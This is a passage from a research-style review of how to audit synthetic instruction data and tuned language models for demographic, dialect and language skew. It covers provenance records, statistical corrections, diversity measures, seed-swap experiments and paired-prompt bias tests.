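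Allocative harm requires somebody to act on what the model writes. The hiring and salary experiments described earlier make such harm plausible when an employer asks a chatbot to rank candidates. It is less plausible in lending if the lender uses a separate statistical model trained on repayment records, because chatbot instruction data wouldn't affect that model. The risk would return if the lender had a chatbot summarise applications or recommend a decision.

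Advice is probably the more common route to harm. A tenant who gets the wrong deadline for reclaiming a deposit can lose the money even if no official treats her unfairly. Similarly, Tang and colleagues count poorer retrieval of health information as an allocative harm because information is itself something people need. They are concerned with answers that are worse because of how someone writes, and they distinguish this from tailoring, which can be useful. For example, a good answer may take a patient's background into account because sickle cell disease is more common in some groups than in others.

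Too few requests from a group could lead to bad advice of this kind, especially if the group's needs are unusual. But the studies here measured accuracy, rankings and stated intentions. None followed people to find out whether they lost a deposit, missed a diagnosis or failed a course.

### Does pretraining matter more?

One objection is that a model learns most of its languages and facts in pretraining, so the mix of instructions hardly matters. Dhaliwal and colleagues' results give this some support. In a statistical analysis of all their runs, accuracy was about 9 points higher when the tuning data included the test language, about 27 points higher with a Qwen model than with a Gemma one, and about 30 points higher with a model ten times the size. The original model seems to matter more than the languages in the tuning data.

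*Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) finds that more English in pretraining data doesn't necessarily hurt other languages, provided the data include enough text in those languages. If instruction data behave similarly, this is another reason to set a minimum number of examples for each group.

But 9 points still matters to people who get wrong answers, and those models gained from multilingual tuning even though their pretraining had already covered many languages. Bad tuning data can also undo the gains from pretraining. The translated exercises, for example, cut Phi-4's score from 28.6 to 1.8. Most developers start from a model that another company has pretrained, so the instructions are the part they can change.

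The objection is stronger for knowledge. If neither the model nor the generator has learned Karnataka's tenancy law, a few hundred synthetic questions about it won't teach the model that law, and may teach it to give confident wrong answers. To serve users who ask about that law, the developer needs reliable text on the subject as well as more requests.

### When being included has a cost

Being missing from a query log can also protect people. A developer who wants more requests from undocumented migrants would have to find out which users are undocumented, or collect conversations in which people reveal it. Someone could then steal, subpoena or misuse the records. Even without names, the way people write can reveal what group they belong to. Tang and colleagues found that a simple classifier could tell the two dialects in their rewritten questions apart almost perfectly from the numbers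 that retrievers use to represent a question. They warn that someone could use such signals to deliberately give a group worse results. The danger remains even though real dialect is presumably harder to detect than the exaggerated version in those questions.

Developers can sometimes include users without watching them. They can pay volunteers who know what they are agreeing to, as Roy Chowdhury and Garimella did, translate existing examples, or generate requests from documents, as Chitale and colleagues did. The last two methods need no private conversations, but they increase the risk of caricature because they rely on assumptions about how people speak or what they care about.

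Chitale and colleagues acknowledge that Wikipedia may favour well-documented urban customs over those of rural or minority communities. A model trained on such data might answer questions about a famous festival in Kolkata well but questions about how a farmer in Assam sells rice poorly. Adding more examples of well-documented urban customs from Assam would increase the state's share of the data without fixing this.

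Automated checks may not catch the problem. When native speakers and GPT-4o rated samples of the Indian data, they agreed 96% to 98% of the time on toxicity, but only 45% to 60% on subtler qualities such as fluency and character consistency. Software that can't reliably judge whether an Assamese sentence sounds natural is also unlikely to detect when the sentence makes Assamese speakers sound ridiculous.

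## Audits that inspect the data

An auditor can learn a lot about an instruction dataset without running the generator or training a model. She can count who and what appears in the query log, the seeds and the synthetic requests to see at which stage a group's share falls. These counts are less certain than they look when a group is small or a program assigns the labels.

### Recording where each request came from

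The auditor should choose the reference population before she sees any counts, because otherwise she could pick the one that makes the data look best. She also has to decide whether to count people, conversations or requests.

Next, the auditor needs each request's history. *Generation Provenance Before Behavior Attribution* (2026), an audit of synthetic clinical speech, recommends keeping the source seed, the selection rule, the generator, the prompt, the temperature and the item's status before and after filtering. A request can have several seeds, as in Self-Instruct, so the record has to allow for more than one.

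Rejected requests belong in the record too, because filtering can change the mix of languages. If 5% of a generator's output is in Swahili, and a filter discards 40% of the Swahili requests but 10% of the others, the Swahili share falls to 3.4%. An auditor who saw only the final dataset might blame the generator for the low share. For this reason, *NeMo Data Designer* (2026), which describes a framework for generating synthetic data, advises checking the mix again after filtering. Some developers of Indian-language pretraining data already publish part of what an auditor would need. *BhashaKritika* (2025) reports discard rates by source and the mix of languages and topics, and the pipeline in *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) lets users trace translated text back to its source.

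The auditor then labels a random sample from each stage. Here is a possible record for one of the invented tax requests from earlier.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | I deliver food on weekends on top of my salary. How much should I set aside for federal tax? |
| Origin | One seed about a W-4, used through its metadata; passed the filter |
| Language and dialect | English, no clear dialect |
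| Region | United States, judging by the subject |
| Subject | Income tax |
| Groups mentioned | Delivery workers |
| Implied author | An employee with a second job; age, sex and ethnicity unknown |

Subject labels should come from the request itself, not from the document it was based on. To test diversity measures in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) labeled each sentence with the topic of the Wikipedia article it came from. One of the researchers checked 750 sentences and found that 17.9% were not about the assigned topic. For example, a sentence labeled as being about prisons was about where the inventor of a metal detector had studied.

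### Who a request mentions and who wrote it

An audit that counts mentions of a group can overstate how well a dataset represents that group's users. The request "My Muslim neighbour has invited me to break the fast. What should I bring?" mentions Muslims, but a Muslim probably didn't write it. A dataset could contain thousands of requests like this and hardly any that a Muslim user would send.

Unlike a real query, a synthetic query has only an implied author, the person a reader would imagine from the text. Most requests imply very little about that person, so audits need to keep "unknown" as a category. If 90% of requests give no hint of the author's age, the ages implied by the other 10% are weak evidence about the whole dataset.

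An implied author is also weak evidence that the data reflect a group's needs. In *Necessary for What?*, Wang, Yen and Ku (2026) had language models answer surveys in place of real people, using each person's earlier answers and a demographic profile. When they swapped the profiles at random, the differences between groups mostly followed the assigned profile rather than the person whose answers the model was given. The models also made groups' attitudes look more alike than they were. A generator told to write as a pensioner may likewise reflect the model's associations with pensioners rather than their actual needs, and an audit that counts implied authors would still count the request as a pensioner's.

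### How certain is a small share?

Suppose 0.5% of the requests in a dataset come from a certain group, and people label a random sample of 10,000 requests without error. The sample would contain about 50 requests from that group. The standard error of a share p in a sample of n is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 0.07 percentage points here. The 95% interval (1.96 standard errors in each direction) is therefore roughly 0.36% to 0.64%. A fall from 0.6% in one sample of this size to 0.5% in another could easily be due to chance.

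This formula assumes that the requests are independent, but requests generated from the same seed (a "family") tend to be alike. In the worst case, the sample consists of 1,000 families of ten requests, and all ten requests in each family belong to the same group. The 50 requests then come from only five families, and the interval widens to roughly 0.2% to 1.2%. An auditor can account for this similarity by drawing whole families at random, with replacement, thousands of times and recalculating the share each time. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses this method, treating comments on the same scientific paper as a family.

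Labelling 10,000 requests by hand is expensive, so the auditor may prefer a classifier. Suppose it detects 80% of the group's requests (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1% of the others (its false-positive rate). The share it reports would be:

0.5% × 0.80 + 99.5% × 0.01 = 0.400% + 0.995% = 1.395%

That is nearly three times the true share, because the 1% applies to a far larger number of requests. Of about 140 flagged requests, only 40 would be right. If the auditor knows the error rates, she can reverse the calculation with a formula from epidemiology, the Rogan–Gladen correction:

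true share = (reported share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

= (1.395% − 1%) / (0.80 − 0.01) = 0.5%

In practice she has to estimate the error rates from requests whose labels she already knows, which adds uncertainty. The next table applies the variance formula in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) to this example.

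| How the auditor labels the 10,000 requests | 95% interval for the true share |
|---|---|
| By hand, without mistakes | 0.36% to 0.64% |
| Classifier with exactly known error rates | 0.21% to 0.79% |
| Classifier tested on 200 of the group's requests and 10,000 others | 0.12% to 0.88% |
| Classifier tested on 200 of the group's requests and 1,000 others | Below zero to 1.33% |

The test in the last row is too small to show whether the group is present. The one in the row above needs more hand-labelling than the classifier was meant to save. Having people check only the 140 flagged requests takes less labelling. They would find about 40 that were flagged correctly, and dividing by the sensitivity of 80% gives an estimate of 50 requests from the group. If the auditor estimates the sensitivity from 200 of the group's requests, the interval for the group's share is about 0.34% to 0.66%, almost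 as narrow as with full labelling. The auditor still has to find those 200 requests, and they have to be about as hard to recognise as the ones in the dataset.

### Languages and dialects that classifiers miss

Language detectors have the same problem with false positives. Caswell, Breiner and colleagues (2020), in *Language ID in the Wild*, describe a language with 10,000 pages on a web of 100 billion. If a detector found 99% of those pages and wrongly flagged only 0.01% of the rest, less than 0.1% of the pages it collected would be in the right language. In their own crawl, half of the text labelled as Oromo, a language of Ethiopia and Kenya, was English sentences that used the word "essay" at least three times.

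Language detectors have improved since then, but not enough to trust their counts of small languages. Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026), in *CommonLID*, tested eight of them on volunteer-labelled web text in 109 languages and found that earlier tests had overestimated accuracy for many languages. Their own sample may also be too easy, because they used existing detectors to find the text. The volunteers sometimes disagreed too, mostly about which kind of Arabic a line was in.

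Chat messages are also harder to label because they can mix languages. *Beyond Bilingual* (2026) studied conversations that included Papiamentu, a creole language spoken in the Dutch Caribbean. One common language detector can't identify Papiamentu, and such tools give each message a single label even when it mixes languages. The study used GPT-5.4-mini to label every message instead. An auditor could do the same but would still have to measure that model's error rates.

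Even the material for measuring error rates is hard to find for English dialects. *DialectLLM* (2026) notes that dedicated benchmarks remain scarce. A classifier tested on real queries may also perform differently on synthetic ones. Suppose a dialect makes up 5% of the log and 4% of the synthetic requests. The classifier detects 70% of the real cases but 95% of the synthetic ones, because the generator exaggerates the dialect, and it wrongly flags 1% of other requests in both. If the auditor corrects both counts with the error rates for real queries, she estimates the dialect's share at 5.0% of the log and 5.4% of the synthetic data, and wrongly concludes that it rose.

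In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found a similar reversal when language models graded other models' answers. On biology questions, the graders were much better at judging one model's answers than another's. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates could lead to a confident but wrong conclusion that the better model was worse. An auditor should therefore test her classifier separately on each stage of the pipeline.

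### Comparing whole populations

With shares for every group, an auditor may want a single figure for how far a dataset is from the reference. DSAP, short for Demographic Similarity from Auxiliary Profiles, provides one. Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2023), in *DSAP*, first use a classifier to estimate the share of each age, sex or racial group. They then compare these shares with a reference, which can be another dataset, equal shares or a real population:

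similarity = 1 − ½ × (sum of the absolute differences between the shares)

The result is 1 when the two profiles are identical and 0 when they share no groups. The same formula works for languages, as in this invented example.

| | English | Spanish | Portuguese | Swahili | Similarity to reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 20% | 20% | 10% | – |
| Dataset A | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0% | 0.90 |
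| Dataset B | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0.90 |

Dataset A has lost all its Swahili, while dataset B has only replaced some English with Spanish, yet they get the same score. An auditor should therefore publish each language's share alongside the total. The log-odds accounting introduced earlier would clearly show the loss in A, because a share of zero has no finite logit.

DSAP can also measure associations by comparing the demographic makeup of one category with that of all the others combined. Suppose a dataset has 100 requests about nurses, 80 of whom are women, and 100 about doctors, 20 of whom are women. Women make up half of the total, so the dataset gets a perfect score of 1 when compared with an even gender split. But the similarity between the nurses and the doctors is only 0.4. Cramér's V, an older measure of association that runs from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), is 0.6.

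An auditor who tests every possible association between groups and subjects will find some by chance. With 20 groups and 50 subjects, there are 1,000 pairs, and about 50 would pass the usual 5% significance test even if no real associations existed. She should list in advance the pairs she considers most important, or confirm surprising results in a new sample.

Dominguez-Catena and colleagues tested DSAP on 20 collections of face photographs, not on text. They argue that using one classifier for every dataset keeps comparisons fair because its biases affect all the datasets similarly. The dialect example shows how that assumption can fail when a classifier handles real and synthetic data differently. The researchers excluded artificial faces because demographic profiling can be unreliable for them. A classifier trained on real users' writing could be similarly unreliable on synthetic text.

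### High diversity without the missing languages

Developers often report a diversity score instead of shares. One of the best known is the Vendi score, from Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*. It starts with a table of how similar each item is to every other, divided by the number of items. The eigenvalues of this table, written λ, add up to 1 and work like the shares of separate kinds of item. The score is then:

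Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ log λ)

The score is 1 if all items are identical and n if n items have nothing in common, so it can be read as the effective number of different kinds of item.

Friedman and Dieng present the score's lack of a reference dataset as an advantage, but it also means that the score can't show what is missing. Suppose one dataset is 99% English and 1% Swahili, each language has 100 equally common kinds of request, and the similarity measure treats the two languages as completely different. This dataset scores about 106, while an English-only dataset with 110 equally common kinds scores 110 and looks more diverse. If the similarity measure instead ignores language and the Swahili requests are translations of the English ones, removing all the Swahili requests doesn't change the score. SynthQuestions could therefore have no requests in languages other than English despite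 its high Vendi score.

*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) describes variants that give rare items more weight. With the variant of order 0.1, the bilingual dataset in this example scores about 172, and the English one still scores 110. This is an improvement, but an English dataset with 200 kinds of request would again score higher than the bilingual one.

Su and colleagues tested 21 diversity measures by changing one feature of a dataset at a time: the number of topics, how evenly the texts were spread among them, or how different the topics were. No measure responded to only one of these features, so a higher score doesn't show which has improved. The Vendi score was among the better measures, while the average distance between pairs of texts, a popular measure, did worse. All the real text in the test was English.

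Other measures, such as Fréchet distance, compare the data with a reference collection. Each item is represented by an embedding, a list of numbers that captures its content, and Fréchet distance compares the average and spread of the two collections' embeddings. It can show that synthetic requests differ from real ones overall. But a group with 0.5% of the requests has little influence on the average, and if the reference is a skewed query log, a small distance may mean that the generator has copied the skew. The result also depends on the embedding. Su and colleagues found that embeddings designed to capture style failed to measure diversity of meaning. Embeddings designed for meaning could likewise miss a loss of dialect.

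### When cleaner data don't help

Some audits check the quality of individual examples instead of each group's share of the data. In *AlpaGasus* and similar methods, a model scores synthetic examples and developers keep the best. *When Audit Quality Fails to Predict Downstream Utility* (Ha Xuan, Tran-Truong and Le, 2026) tested whether examples that pass such checks make better training data in Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Yoruba.

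The experiment covered two tasks, sorting news by topic and recognising positive or negative sentiment, in eight combinations of task and language. For each combination, the researchers took 64 human-labelled examples and had a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model write more. Five selection methods each chose 64 synthetic examples from the same pool. For each method, the researchers trained a small classifier on the human examples and the chosen synthetic ones.

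The simplest method kept the first 64 examples. The AlpaGasus-style method kept those that a larger Qwen model rated highest, and the DEITA-style method combined ratings with complexity and diversity. The researchers' own methods, CoSDA-EQ and CoSDA-V2, first rejected an example if it was too close to the test data, if superficial clues gave away its label, or if another classifier didn't assign the intended label to a version rewritten to have a different label. CoSDA-EQ then filled its quota at random from the remaining examples, while CoSDA-V2 ranked them by a combined score.

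The table gives averages over the eight combinations. The final score, macro-F1, combines how many examples of each category the classifier finds with how often it is right when it assigns that category. A perfect score is 1.

| Selection method | Labels judged correct | Chosen examples that still broke a rule | Macro-F1 of trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 64 | 76.7% | 48.6% | 0.167 |
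| AlpaGasus-style | 89.0% | 24.6% | 0.202 |
| DEITA-style | 86.9% | 29.9% | 0.128 |
| CoSDA-EQ | 83.6% | 10.9% | 0.133 |
| CoSDA-V2 | 90.4% | 16.2% | 0.163 |

CoSDA-V2 had the most correct labels but did no better than taking the first 64. The rank correlation between correct labels and final scores was 0.10 (1 means two rankings agree fully, and 0 means they are unrelated). Within individual combinations, the correlation averaged 0.04, ranging from 0.90 for Hausa sentiment to negative values in four of the eight. For Amharic news, CoSDA-V2 scored 0.105, against 0.286 for the first 64.

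Ha Xuan and colleagues suggest that strict selection removed examples the classifier needed, but their evidence is weak. CoSDA-V2 did worse where more of its chosen examples still broke the rules, which could instead mean that it had run out of clean ones. With only eight cases, the pattern could also be chance. Greater diversity doesn't explain why the AlpaGasus-style selection won either, because it was the least diverse of the five. The DEITA-style selection was the most diverse and had the lowest final score.

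The results support a narrower conclusion than the title suggests. The classifiers barely worked, and in three combinations nearly all the methods had identical scores. Without those three, the correlation rises to 0.50, so the quality checks may have had some predictive value. The researchers used only one random seed, and neither CoSDA-V2 nor the AlpaGasus-style method was reliably better than taking the first 64 examples. No speakers of the languages checked the text. Still, the study gives developers no reason to assume that a cleaner dataset trains a better model, and the researchers sensibly recommend reporting both data quality and model performance for the same selected data.

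### Linguistic properties and cultural performance

Masoud and colleagues, whose dataset measures failed to predict cultural performance consistently, also tested whether the measures could help select examples.

The researchers calculated the measures from 1,000 examples per dataset. Many of the measures rise and fall together, so the researchers combined them into three components for each language. These components captured 84% of the variation among the Arabic datasets, 88% among the Chinese and 96% among the Japanese. The first component mostly reflected similarity of meaning, the second mostly reflected variety of wording, and the third differed by language.

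One of the strong correlations, 0.85, was between the first component and the Llama model's scores on a test of Arabic cultural knowledge. But three components, three models and roughly a dozen tests give about 100 correlations for Arabic alone, and around five of those would look significant by chance.

The selection experiment is more informative. For each component, Masoud and colleagues chose examples from each of five datasets that scored high on an approximation of the component, examples that scored low, and a random set of the same size. They trained three models on each set, so each row below covers 15 comparisons with random selection.

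| Selection | Better than random | Tied | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese, high on first component | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Japanese, low on first component | 2 | 10 | 3 |
| Arabic, high on third component | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Arabic, low on third component | 8 | 4 | 3 |

The Japanese result suggests that examples high on the first component are useful, though the advantage came mostly from the Llama model. In the Arabic result, high and low examples both beat random ones, so an auditor couldn't tell whether a dataset should have more or less of the property. The Chinese results were weaker and came from smaller sets. Such measures can help an auditor decide which datasets to test first, but they can't replace testing a trained model.

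### Data statements and datasheets

Developers can save auditors a lot of work by documenting their data. Data statements, which Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed in 2018, describe why the developers chose the texts, which language varieties they contain, and who the speakers and annotators were. Datasheets, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed, cover a dataset's purpose, contents, collection, processing, uses and maintenance. Ha Xuan and colleagues published a data statement and a datasheet with their audit records, including known failures and a procedure for people who want their content removed.

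Synthetic requests don't fit the section on speakers in Bender and Friedman's data statement framework. A useful data statement would describe the people behind the seeds, name the generator, and report the implied authors separately. Chitale and colleagues, who followed the framework for their Indian-language data, report the education, region, age and gender of the native speakers who rated it. This helps readers judge the ratings but doesn't show whose needs the requests reflect. A complete data statement can still describe a badly skewed dataset, and an auditor has to check its figures like any others.

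### Measuring groups without exposing people

To compare authors at every stage, an auditor needs to know who wrote the original queries, but recording this can put the writers' privacy at risk. In Wang, Yen and Ku's sample of 1,000 US survey respondents, four demographic fields singled out 0.1% of people, eight survey answers singled out 18%, and the fields and answers combined singled out 90%. A chat history can reveal far more than eight survey answers, so adding even a few demographic labels to a query log could be dangerous.

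One workaround is to take the missing information from another dataset. Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Internal Data*, consider a bank that knows its customers' occupations but not their race. They combine its records with census data on occupation and race to create artificial customer records that include both. In tests on standard datasets about income, reoffending and credit, fairness measures calculated this way came close to those calculated from the real data.

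Inferring users' race from their location would work badly for finding skew in a query log. WildChat records approximate locations, so an auditor could assign each US state's racial mix to the users there. But that assumes a state's chatbot users have the same racial mix as its residents, which is what the auditor is trying to check.

Asking volunteers to state their own age, sex or ethnicity avoids that assumption, but samples of volunteers are small. The four-country ChatGPT study had 1,252 people. A group that made up 0.5% of them would have about six members, and the 95% confidence interval for its share would be roughly 0.2% to 1.0%. The people most worried about exposure are also presumably the least likely to volunteer.

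A company could instead run a classifier on its own logs, keep only the totals for each group and delete the individual labels, so that a leak would do less damage. But nobody could then check the labels for mistakes, and for a group with a 0.5% share, most of what the classifier flagged might be wrong.

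## Audits that run experiments on the pipeline and the model

Counting requests can show that a group's share fell between the seeds and the synthetic data, but not whether different seeds would have prevented the drop or what a model learned from the data. Finding out requires experiments. An auditor can test the first by changing the seeds and rerunning the pipeline, and the second by changing the wording of a question and comparing the trained model's answers.

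### Swapping the seeds

Suppose an auditor suspects that a model serves Portuguese speakers badly because they wrote only 2% of the seeds but make up 10% of the reference population. She runs the pipeline with the original seeds, with a rebalanced set in which Portuguese speakers wrote 10%, and with no seeds. She keeps the generator, temperature, filters and number of requests the same. She labels the output, trains the same small model on each dataset, and tests all the models on the same real questions from Portuguese speakers and other users.

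| Seeds | Portuguese share of output | Good answers for Portuguese speakers | Good answers for others | Service gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1% | 60% | 80% | 20 points |
| Rebalanced | 6% | 69% | 79% | 10 points |
| None | 3% | 63% | 78% | 15 points |

The first two rows show the effect of the seeds. Rebalancing them raises the Portuguese share of the output, which gives the propagation slope, and halves the service gap. The remaining 10 points must have other causes, such as pretraining, the generator's poor Portuguese or harder test questions. The last row shows the generator's default output, without seeds. In this example, the original seeds pull the Portuguese share below that default, so the developer would have served Portuguese speakers better with no seeds than with seeds from the log.

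The auditor should report the score for each group as well as the gap, because the gap can also shrink when the better-served groups get worse answers. *Cyborg Data* (2025) illustrates a related problem by comparing essay-scoring models trained on different mixtures of original and synthetic data. Models trained on more synthetic data gave lower scores to every demographic group, which could mean they became harsher in general rather than more unfair to one group.

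Rebalancing the seeds is hard. If the auditor copies the few Portuguese seeds five times, their share rises but they cover no new subjects. If she collects new ones from paid volunteers, these may differ from the log in difficulty or subject as well as in language. She can check for this with a fourth version, in which she replaces the same number of seeds with volunteers' questions but keeps the original mix of languages. The version without seeds also has a problem, because removing the examples changes the prompt and may change the format of the generator's output. Pipelines that keep real prompts word for word can't be run without seeds.

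Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) ran the closest published precedent for this experiment in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They swapped whole instruction datasets between two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, tuning each model three times on its own instruction data and three times on the other's. They then tested the models for 32 cognitive biases, such as giving a higher estimate after seeing an irrelevant high number.

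Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. On a measure of how well the models fit into groups, where 1 is a perfect fit, grouping by pretraining scored 0.104 and grouping by instruction data scored 0.028. Both figures are low, so neither grouping explains the biases well. OLMo and T5 differ in design as well as pretraining text, although Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral. The study measured cognitive biases rather than service gaps, but its result is a good reason to repeat a seed swap with at least two pretrained models. Otherwise, the auditor might mistake a peculiarity of one model for a general effect of the seeds.

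### Repeats and costs

Two runs of a pipeline on the same seed data will differ, because the generator samples words at random and training takes the examples in a random order. Each repeat should therefore generate a new dataset before training, because retraining on the same dataset would leave out the variation from the generator.

A standard formula gives the number of repeats for each version of the seeds:

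repeats ≈ 15.7 × σ² / d²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the service gap between repeats, and d is the change that the auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting at the usual 5% significance level. If σ is 2 points, detecting a 3-point change requires 7 repeats and detecting a 1-point change requires 63. The auditor needs several repeats anyway to estimate σ.

The formula reproduces the figures for speech models in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026). Detecting a difference of 0.5 on one measure of unfairness would take 5 repeats for ethnic groups but 94 for accents. These numbers are rough because the estimates of σ come from only six runs, and the researchers say 94 means "more than anyone will train".

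Some outcomes vary much less than others across repeated runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports three training runs of a 35-billion-parameter model that differed only by chance. The models' scores differed by more than the effect of any change the researchers made to the data or method, yet all three models reasoned entirely in Greek, as intended. In *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026), a measure of bias in a model's internal representations also varied little across three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.003. An auditor would need few repeated runs to use such a measure, but would first have to show that it predicts which users get worse answers.

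Running each of the three versions 7 times requires 21 datasets and 21 trained models. If each dataset has 20,000 pairs, the generator writes 420,000 pairs, which would cost about $4,000 at Alpaca's 2023 price of just under a cent each. Tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on one dataset would take very roughly an hour on a current data-centre chip, so all 21 runs would take about a day. Judging the answers could easily cost more. If each model answers 1,000 questions and a fluent speaker spends two minutes on each answer, the judging would take 700 hours.

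### When small models mislead

These experiments are practical only because the models are small, and the seeds may affect a large model differently. The evidence on this comes mostly from pretraining. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained models of 40 to 760 million parameters on each of ten datasets and compared their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, on six tests. Datasets that gave a 57-million-parameter model a higher loss generally did the same for the largest model, which used 175 times as much computing power. This was true even on some tests where the small models did no better than guessing. But on two question-answering tests, the smallest models' losses predicted the largest model's poorly.

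Training settings can also change the result. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared a web dataset with a more strictly deduplicated version. The original produced the better model at one learning rate, which sets how much each example changes the model, but the stricter version did at a slightly higher one. With very low learning rates, a 125-million-parameter model ranked 23 datasets almost exactly as a carefully tuned billion-parameter model did. An audit that swaps seeds therefore needs to try more than one learning rate, since a single rate might happen to suit the original seeds or the rebalanced ones.

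Some abilities are hard to predict from small models of any size. *DataDecide* (2025), which covers 25 datasets and 14 model sizes, gives the example of a test of reasoning about social situations. Service gaps could also be hard to predict, because a small model may answer both groups so badly that no gap appears. A sensible approach is to run the experiment at two or three sizes, check whether rebalancing helps at each, and confirm the result with one pair of larger models.

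### Paired prompts

In a paired-prompt test, an auditor asks a model the same question twice, changing only a name, the dialect or the language. She then compares the answers for accuracy, tone or whatever else matters to the user. Testing one finished model can reveal unequal treatment but not its source. To see whether the seeds affected the unequal treatment, she can run the same test on every model from a seed swap.

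Changing only one thing is difficult, because a first name can suggest age and class as well as ethnicity, and a translated question may be harder to understand than the original. The result can also depend on the question's exact wording. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) measured this with harmless choices in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*. They asked four models 4,442 questions such as "Choose a random popular butterfly", 30 times each, then put each question in 30 everyday settings, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation.

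The instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 always chose the monarch when asked directly and chose it in 93% of the everyday settings. When asked for a random number, it answered 42 in 73% of direct attempts but in only 13% of the settings. On average, the models strongly favoured one answer to 52.8% of the direct questions, but only about a quarter of these preferences persisted when the setting changed. The study didn't compare social groups, but a gap between two names in one prompt could also disappear in other settings, so an auditor should test each pair in many settings.

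### Dialect tests and the problem with earlier pairs

Several well-known tests of dialect bias relied on pairs of texts that differed in more than dialect. Researchers collected tweets in African American English and paid crowdworkers to rewrite them in standard American English. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, point out that the instructions told workers to spell out acronyms, correct punctuation and remove emoticons. Many workers also removed swear words, although they had been told to keep nearly all of them. In more than 10% of pairs, the original contained more swearing than the rewrite. If a model rates the writer of the original less favorably, the cause may be the swearing or informality rather than the dialect.

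Tweets are also a poor guide to how people use a chatbot, so Harvey and colleagues propose tests based on tasks its users actually have. In their five-step framework, the auditor chooses a chatbot, collects realistic questions, rewrites them in several dialects, gathers the answers, and compares their quality. The standard for quality depends on the product. For example, a shopping assistant should answer a direct question, while a tutor may be right to withhold the answer.

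Researchers tested Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, with 720 prompts in six varieties of English. Some prompts were also in lower case, without punctuation or with typing errors. The researchers recorded whether each answer was wrong and whether it expressed uncertainty. Rufus made significantly more mistakes in African American, Indian and Singaporean English than in standard American English.

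Many of the failures were caused by leaving out the verb "to be", which speakers of African American and Singaporean English can do, as in "This jacket machine washable?" Rufus failed on 25 of 36 such questions (69%), usually by searching for other jackets, but on only 6 of 108 otherwise identical questions that included the verb (6%). This result is more useful to a developer than an average score because it suggests which examples to add.

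The main weakness is that software rewrote the questions. The program changes grammar to match linguists' descriptions of each dialect but leaves most of the vocabulary alone. Many questions in Chicano English came out unchanged, so a small gap for that dialect is weak evidence of how well Rufus serves its speakers. Some Appalachian versions had so many changes that the researchers discarded them and tried again. Harvey and colleagues say that such a test shows bias against text in a dialect, not against the people who speak it. They would prefer to use questions from actual speakers, which cost more.

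The researchers also tested an imitation of Rufus, built from another company's model and instructions that someone claimed to have extracted from Rufus. In over 90% of cases, the two agreed on whether to express uncertainty. This is weaker evidence of similarity than it sounds, because if each had expressed uncertainty in a random 5% of its answers, they would have agreed 90.5% of the time by chance.

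### Swapping names 1.9 billion times

Paired prompts can also test for association bias, by changing who or what a text is about rather than who seems to be asking. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, did this on a very large scale. They had GPT-5.1 write about 1,000 sentences for each of several tasks, with a blank for the name of a politician, country or company. In one sentence, a country publishes an ambitious plan but can't support its funding claims when partners ask for proof. A model that classifies the country's credibility should choose "not credible" whether the name is Sweden or Algeria.

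The researchers tried every suitable name in every sentence, with 16 models, three languages and four prompt styles, for about 1.9 billion results. For each sentence, they scored each name by how many standard deviations it moved the model's prediction from the average for all names. Western countries averaged 0.277, while countries of the Global South averaged −0.053. The pattern persisted in Russian and Chinese, and Russia itself scored lower in Russian than in English. Larger models tended to show stronger biases, which is another reason not to rely on small ones.

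To check whether artificial sentences give realistic results, Elbouanani and colleagues repeated the test with news articles, tweets, financial texts and fact-checked statements. In their main comparison, which used two Llama models, scores from real and synthetic text had correlations of 0.74 to 0.98. This is good evidence that the ranking of names doesn't depend on the artificial sentences. But the check was not fully independent, because GPT-5.1 had also rewritten real sentences to remove clues such as gender and geography.

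The scores can make a trivial difference look large. Suppose a model gives "not credible" an average probability of 98% for some sentence, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point across countries. A country at 98.5% would score −1 for that sentence, although the model chooses the same label for every country. Having many results doesn't fix this, because it reduces only random error. The researchers also acknowledge that a score may partly reflect knowledge of the world rather than prejudice. Nor do the scores show who gets good answers, since a model could underrate Algeria's credibility and still answer Algerians' questions well.

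### Questions written to provoke bias

An auditor who writes her own pairs can find only the biases she thinks of. Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs*, used a program to search for others. A language model writes a question with a blank for the user's sex, race or religion, and the model under test answers it three times for each group. Another model, the judge, compares the answers. The program keeps and varies the questions that produce the most bias, and looks for new topics.

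The judge rates the strength of the bias from 1 to 5. The program lowers the question's score if the difference between groups is relevant to the question, if the answers openly acknowledge the bias, or if the model refuses to answer for one group. A bias rated 3 that is irrelevant to the question and unacknowledged scores 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.92, just above the threshold of 1.8. A bias rated 4 that the model partly acknowledges, with an acknowledgment rating of 3 out of 5, scores 4 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 1.28, which is below the threshold.

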